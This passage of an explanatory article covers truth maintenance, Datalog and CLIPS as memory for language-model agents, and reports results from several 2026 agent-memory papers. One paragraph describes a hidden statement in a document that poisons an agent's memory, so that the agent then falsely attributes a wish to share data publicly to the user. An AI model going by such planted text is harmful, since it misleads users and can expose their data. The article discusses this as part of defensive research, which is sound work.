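This function handles circular dependencies, which would send the two Prolog rules into an endless loop unless the model also turned on tabling. But it answers only one kind of question, so the model would have to write more code to list every affected object or explain why app is affected. Prolog can list the objects with the same two rules, and an engine can return the derivation as the explanation. Reviewers would also find the Python function harder to compare with a written policy, because most of its code handles the search and only one line mentions revocation.

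For a single calculation, such as a baggage fee, Python is probably the better choice. Prolog is more useful when people will check a set of rules once and then use it for many different questions.

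## The engine as a memory for a model

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it. Most memory software saves text, such as "app passed verification", searches it when a new request arrives, and puts the best matches into the prompt. An inference engine can also derive facts that nobody stated, such as "app is affected", detect when two stored statements conflict, and withdraw a conclusion when one of its premises turns out to be false.

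Withdrawal is the hardest of these to do with stored text. The sentence "app passed verification" stays in the store after someone revokes the key, and it doesn't mention the key.

### Truth maintenance before and after a revocation

Truth maintenance means recording the support for each conclusion so that a program can withdraw the conclusion when that support fails. Jon Doyle described an influential system of this kind in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes such a program as a problem solver, which applies the rules, and a truth maintenance system (TMS), which records each inference as a justification and determines which statements the program should currently believe. The TMS treats statements as labels without internal structure, so it can't apply R1 or R2 itself.

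In Doyle's system, every statement is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification lists the statements that must be in and the statements that must be out for it to be valid. A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification. If it currently has none, it is out, but its opposite is not necessarily in.

Suppose the problem solver has supplied justifications for the release rules and treats a key as revoked once a notice arrives, unless the registry has withdrawn the notice.

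| Statement | Must be in | Must be out | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revoked(key) | notice received | notice withdrawn | out | in |
| affected(key) | revoked(key) | – | out | in |
| affected(lib) | depends_on(lib, key), affected(key) | – | out | in |
| affected(app) | depends_on(app, lib), affected(lib) | – | out | in |
| may_publish(app) | reviewed(app) | affected(app) | in | out |

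When the notice arrives, the update goes like this:

1. "Notice received" becomes in, so revoked(key) has a valid justification and becomes in too.
2. The same happens to affected(key), affected(lib) and affected(app), in that order.
3. The justification for may_publish(app) requires affected(app) to be out, so it is no longer valid. The permission has no other justification, and the TMS withdraws it.

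If the registry later withdraws the notice, the TMS reverses the changes and restores the permission. The problem solver doesn't have to apply rules R1 through R3 again, because the TMS has kept the justifications. A TMS would also have removed the permission that stayed in memory after the CLIPS version of R3 fired too early.

Circular dependencies can keep a conclusion in place after its original reason is gone. Suppose someone revokes parser by mistake, which makes both parser and printer affected because they depend on each other. After the registry corrects the mistake, affected(parser) and affected(printer) each still have a justification that rests on the other. A program that accepted any justification whose conditions were in would block both libraries forever. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, so statements supported only by each other cannot be in.

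### Contradictory information

Sources can also conflict. Suppose the notice lists the key as revoked, but a status page lists it as valid. The program assumes that the notice is genuine and the page is current, unless it has evidence to the contrary. In Doyle's system, the problem solver marks the two claims about the key as a contradiction. The TMS traces the contradiction back to the two assumptions, chooses one as the culprit, and adds a justification that makes it out. For example, it might conclude that the page is outdated.

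The program then has a single consistent set of beliefs, but it may have dropped the wrong assumption. De Kleer objected that keeping only one set made it hard to compare equally plausible alternatives or return to an earlier one. His assumption-based TMS labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows.

Let N be the assumption that the notice is genuine, B that the build log listing the dependencies is accurate, and S that the status page is current. The labels are then:

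- revoked(key): {N}
- affected(app): {B, N}
- valid(key): {S}

The TMS works out a conclusion's label by taking one set from the label of each condition and combining them, and it repeats this for every possible choice of sets. It then drops any set that contains a smaller one. If a second build log, L, shows that app also uses key directly, the label of affected(app) gains the set {L, N}.

The conflict makes {N, S} a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. The TMS removes any set containing it from the labels, without having to choose between the notice and the status page. Assuming B and N, app is affected, because {B, N} is in the label of affected(app). Assuming B and S, the program can't derive this. If the notice turns out to be a forgery, {N} becomes a nogood, and the TMS removes every set containing N, which leaves affected(app) with an empty label.

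One of de Kleer's applications was finding faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction must be false, which narrows down the fault.

This flexibility can require a lot of computation, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. If every dependency in the earlier 20-layer example is a separate assumption, the label for the top package contains 524,288 sets, one for each witness. De Kleer acknowledged that his system was designed to find all solutions and did extra work when only a few were needed. His basic version also doesn't allow "not" in justifications, so R3 would need one of the extensions he described elsewhere.

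### Why a limited window hides the failure

The memory of a language-model agent rarely contains justifications, and the agent receives only the few records that the software retrieves for a request. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, FALLOUT, to measure how often these limits lead an agent to publish something that no longer passes verification.

In one of its simulated histories, a user pastes in a list showing that a library called grouse depends on a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. The agent checks all three and they pass. In session 23 the user mentions that someone has revoked onyx, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse. Every record in the agent's memory was true when the software wrote it, but the software retrieves the record that grouse passed and nothing about onyx, and the agent publishes grouse.

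A more capable model could not have avoided this by reasoning harder. Two memories could be identical except that one also records that onyx has failed. If the request retrieves the same records from both, the agent sees the same text and makes the same decision. That decision is wrong in one of the two cases, because grouse should be held back only if onyx has failed. The agent can be sure of getting both cases right only by checking grouse again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

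This argument applies only when the window contains no information about the failed object. With a memory of separate facts, the agent made 657 such decisions without checking and published the failing object in 645 of them. In another 318 cases, the window mentioned the failed object, but the agent still published in 199 of them. To avoid this, it would have had to work out the chain of dependencies from fragments, which it often failed to do.

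A larger window helps only partly. Even when both the agent and the model that wrote its memory could see the whole store, the agent published 25% of the objects that failed because of something upstream.

Better retrieval is another possible remedy. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, used recorded links between an agent's actions to choose what to put in the context window. With these links, the share of queries for which all the evidence fitted within a 2,048-token limit rose by 4.55 percentage points overall and by 11.83 points for queries needing several facts. The agent is then more likely to see the relevant records, but it still has to draw the right conclusion from them.

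### How Tether withdraws verdicts

In Tether, the memory system that Wang and colleagues propose, a language model writes new memory records after each session. Whenever it records a verdict, it also lists the exact versions of the objects that the verdict depends on. These dependencies are easiest to see at this point because the user has often just pasted the objects into the conversation.

When a request arrives, an ordinary program follows these dependency lists through the entire store. It withdraws a passing verdict if anything upstream has failed, has no settled verdict, or has a newer version mentioned in the store. The agent then sees the verdict as "not established" and can check the object again, but it doesn't see the dependencies or why the program withdrew the verdict.

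In Datalog, the withdrawal rule would look roughly like this:

```
suspect(V)   :- not_passing(V).
suspect(V)   :- has_newer_version(V).
withdrawn(V) :- derived_from(V, U), suspect(U).
withdrawn(V) :- derived_from(V, U), withdrawn(U).
```

Tether does truth maintenance with a single fixed rule. A user can't add a rule that ignores libraries used only in tests, as they could with a general inference engine, and it never derives a new passing verdict. These limits make it fast, and following the dependencies takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request.

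The main experiment had 60 simulated worlds covering software, research and manufacturing, with 2,903 objects that a user asked the agent to publish. An agent without memory first recorded the conversations, so every memory system received the same history. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna wrote the records and acted as the agent. It was instructed to reuse what was already established in memory and check only what was still open. The verification tool reported whether an object passed but did not give the reason.

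| Memory | Published, of objects failing because of something upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, A-Mem links notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of dated facts. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent checked most objects anyway.

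Of the 1,364 objects that failed because of something upstream, the agent published 844 when its memory held separate facts and four when it used Tether. The instructions for writing the two memories differed by only one paragraph. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything.

Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe, so the recorded dependencies mainly reduced the number of checks. The benchmark favours this method because the failures in it come late and close together. In a real registry with new notices every day, the method would soon amount to checking everything.

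Tether's rule about newer versions is deliberately cautious. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, each because something upstream had a newer version. A fresh check doesn't prevent the next withdrawal, so the agent has to check the same object again whenever someone asks about it.

Tether recomputes the withdrawals for each request and never stores them. Storing them raised the rate of unsafe publication from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later records received withdrawn verdicts that nobody had stated in a conversation, and it sometimes changed them back to "passed". Giving the agent the upstream records and leaving the reasoning to it was also less safe, with an unsafe publication rate of 2.6%, and used 55% more tokens.

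### When dependencies and verdicts arrive separately

In the main experiment, users always stated the dependencies in the same message where they asked for the verdict. The researchers also generated 20 worlds in which some dependencies came in a separate session.

| When the user stated the dependencies | Dependencies Tether recorded | Unsafe publications with Tether | Unsafe publications with separate facts |
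|---|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The limited window also causes errors when the model writes to memory. When the dependencies came before the verdict, the model had to find them among the records it retrieved. It recorded all 274 that it retrieved and none of the 52 that it didn't. When they came after the verdict, the model had to add them to it. Even with that verdict in view, it added only 162 of 236. Its instructions mentioned updating a verdict when its standing changed, but a newly stated dependency doesn't change a verdict's standing.

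The withdrawal rule still worked when the recorded chain was complete. In those cases the agent published one of 370 failing objects, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether in these conditions, at 2–3%, because the agent checked more than 90% of the objects. When the researchers told it to rely on memory, it published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. The better choice of memory depends partly on how much work a check takes. Wang and colleagues advise an agent that must avoid even one bad publication to verify everything if its dependencies may be incomplete.

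### A Datalog session that keeps its conclusions

A general engine can also serve as working memory for an agent that asks many questions about the same data. In *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt*, Pinheiro (2026) gave agents a Datalog session that stays open between questions and keeps its rules, facts and derived facts.

Suppose an agent wants to know which objects are affected in the release example. It sends the session R1 and R2, followed by a query:

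```
answer(X) :- affected(X).
?- answer(X).
```

The session handles a call in four steps:

1. It parses the program and rejects it if it contains an error or exceeds the engine's limits, such as five variables in a rule.
2. It compares the program with the previous one for the same question. It then sends the engine only the difference, as rules and facts to insert or retract.
3. It reads the answer from the updated facts.
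4. It returns the answer with a summary of how many facts the update added or removed.

To find next which affected objects someone has reviewed, the agent needs only one new rule, `answer(X) :- affected(X), reviewed(X)`. The engine already has the `affected` facts, so it doesn't derive them again. If someone then removes `revoked(key)`, the engine withdraws the three facts that followed from it.

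In incremental evaluation, the engine gives each insertion of a rule or fact a weight of +1 and each retraction a weight of −1. It then uses stored intermediate results to work out how the change affects the closure. If we added another object that depends on the first to the earlier chain of 100 affected objects, the engine would derive one new conclusion without deriving the other 100 again.

Updating can be slower than starting again, because the engine has to undo the consequences of whatever the agent drops. When agents revised a program by dropping rules, the median update took 73 milliseconds, while evaluating the new program from scratch took 37. But when the researcher changed one rule in a program whose other rules had produced a very large relation, the update took about 2 milliseconds, while starting again took 36 seconds.

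The session accepts only positive Datalog, so an agent couldn't enter R3. The agent could ask for the affected objects and exclude them itself, but the engine wouldn't guarantee the exclusion.

Pinheiro tested agents on chains of related questions, each with one exact answer, about three collections of facts: a university, a social network and a family tree. In 12 of the 16 questions, an agent could reuse something from an earlier question. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 179 of 180 cases when the session kept their rules automatically. In 46 of those cases, Haiku wrote the same rules again and the session matched them to the rules it had kept. When Haiku had to mark which rules to keep, reuse fell to 99 of 144 cases. With SQL or Python, where Haiku had to store results itself, it reused something in only two of 288 cases.

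On the largest version of the university data, with about 13 million facts, a chain of seven questions took these median times:

| Model | Datalog session | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31.2 s | 48.2 s | 56.3 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.0 s | 45.2 s | 96.8 s |

The table overstates the benefit of memory for Haiku. Datalog sessions that discarded the rules after each question took 36.7 seconds, so keeping them accounts for only about a third of the 17-second advantage over SQL. Most of the rest came from shorter programs and faster evaluation.

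Opus matched the Datalog session by storing intermediate results in SQL tables. These tables go out of date when the facts change. In a further test, Pinheiro changed the facts between questions, so that reusing an old copy would have made 11 of the 16 answers wrong. Opus had information that the data could change, and it defined views instead of storing tables. A view is a saved query that the database runs again each time someone uses it.

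Three questions about chains of co-authors took about four seconds each with SQL and roughly a tenth of a second or less in the Datalog session, where updating the derived facts took about a millisecond. All the agents answered every question correctly while the data changed, so the engine's advantage in this test was speed. An agent that reused an old table might have made mistakes, but neither model did.

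### CLIPS rules for remembered facts

Pinheiro's agents started with formal facts, but a personal assistant has to extract its facts from conversation. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a memory system in which a language model extracts the facts and CLIPS rules determine what happens to them.

The model turns each exchange into at most ten triples, such as "user – works_at – Google", each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The rules discard triples with a confidence below 0.3, sort the rest into categories, and compare them with what is already in memory. A person can speak several languages, so a new language doesn't replace an old one. For relations that should have only one value, such as a person's home, a new value replaces the old one. If a user mentions that their cat has died, a rule removes the fact that they have the cat.

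Other rules determine how long to keep a fact. Personal details and preferences go straight into long-term memory. Temporary facts move there after the assistant has used them three times, and the system deactivates those not used within 24 hours. It keeps deactivated facts for later inspection, along with the text they came from. Users can view and edit their memories.

Sultan and colleagues call the conflict rules truth maintenance, but their published data model has no links from one fact to the facts it depends on. If an assistant had noted that a user commutes by train because of where they live, a new address would replace the old one, but the note about the train would remain.

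The paper describes the system as production-ready and lists benchmarks for future testing, but reports no quantitative evaluation, such as figures for accuracy, speed or user satisfaction. Its claims that the memory is reliable and trustworthy are therefore based on the design.

### Facts recorded wrongly or never recorded

One of the paper's examples contains an extraction error. The user says, "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View." The model extracts the new employer but also records, with 0.85 confidence, that the user lives in Mountain View. Memory already lists Menlo Park as the user's home, so the rules replace the old address with the new one and put it in long-term memory. Sultan and colleagues present this as a successful belief revision, although the user said nothing about moving.

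The rule worked as intended. It can't compare the triple with the user's sentence, and 0.85 is far above the threshold for discarding a fact. In later conversations, the assistant's prompt will include the wrong address under a heading that describes it as a known fact. An error in memory can affect every later answer until someone notices it, whereas a translation error in a single question spoils only one answer.

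Recording where a fact came from can help prevent a claim from being attributed to the wrong source. In *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a document contains a hidden statement that the user wants to share data publicly. A model includes this in a summary of the user's preferences, and the agent later tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." If the agent then summarises its own memory several times, the claim can appear to have several sources.

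He and Yu propose recording where each claim came from and what type it is, so that a model's guess can't later be treated as something the user said. Two records count as independent confirmation only if they share no original source. Before the agent makes a statement about the user or itself, a separate check compares the statement with this evidence. In 24 hand-written test cases, the method blocked all 19 unsupported statements and allowed all five supported ones. The cases were already in structured form and involved no language model. Their formal guarantee assumes correct extraction, so it doesn't cover sentences that a model misreads.

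Omissions are harder to find because they leave nothing to inspect. In Tether's main experiment, the agent published 15 failing objects, including those that had themselves failed, and the cause in every case was a failure that the writing model hadn't recorded. The user had mentioned a notice in passing while asking for something else, and the writing model recorded the request but left the old verdict in place.

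Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, missed much more and made 535 unsafe publications when it both wrote the memory and acted as the agent. Missing dependencies caused 210 of these, and unrecorded failures caused the rest. The agent never published an object whose verdict Tether had withdrawn.

Missing dependencies are more dangerous than false ones. Losses compound along a chain, so a memory that loses 10% of its links leaves about 27% of three-link chains incomplete. When the researchers removed 10% of the links, the rate of unsafe publication rose from 0.3% to 10.5%. Adding false links barely changed that rate but led to extra checks. A developer who worries more about unsafe publications than about extra checks should therefore instruct the writing model to include doubtful dependencies.

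Some of these errors are avoidable when the information is already formal. Wang and colleagues also ran tests with real security advisories for the programming language Go. Tether's writing model correctly copied 332 of 334 dependencies from the files in which Go projects list them. But when a user mentioned in passing an advisory that gave only a range of versions, the model marked just one of 17 affected versions as failing. An ordinary program can compare a version number with a range, so a developer could send advisories and dependency files directly to the engine and use the language model only for information that appears only in conversation.
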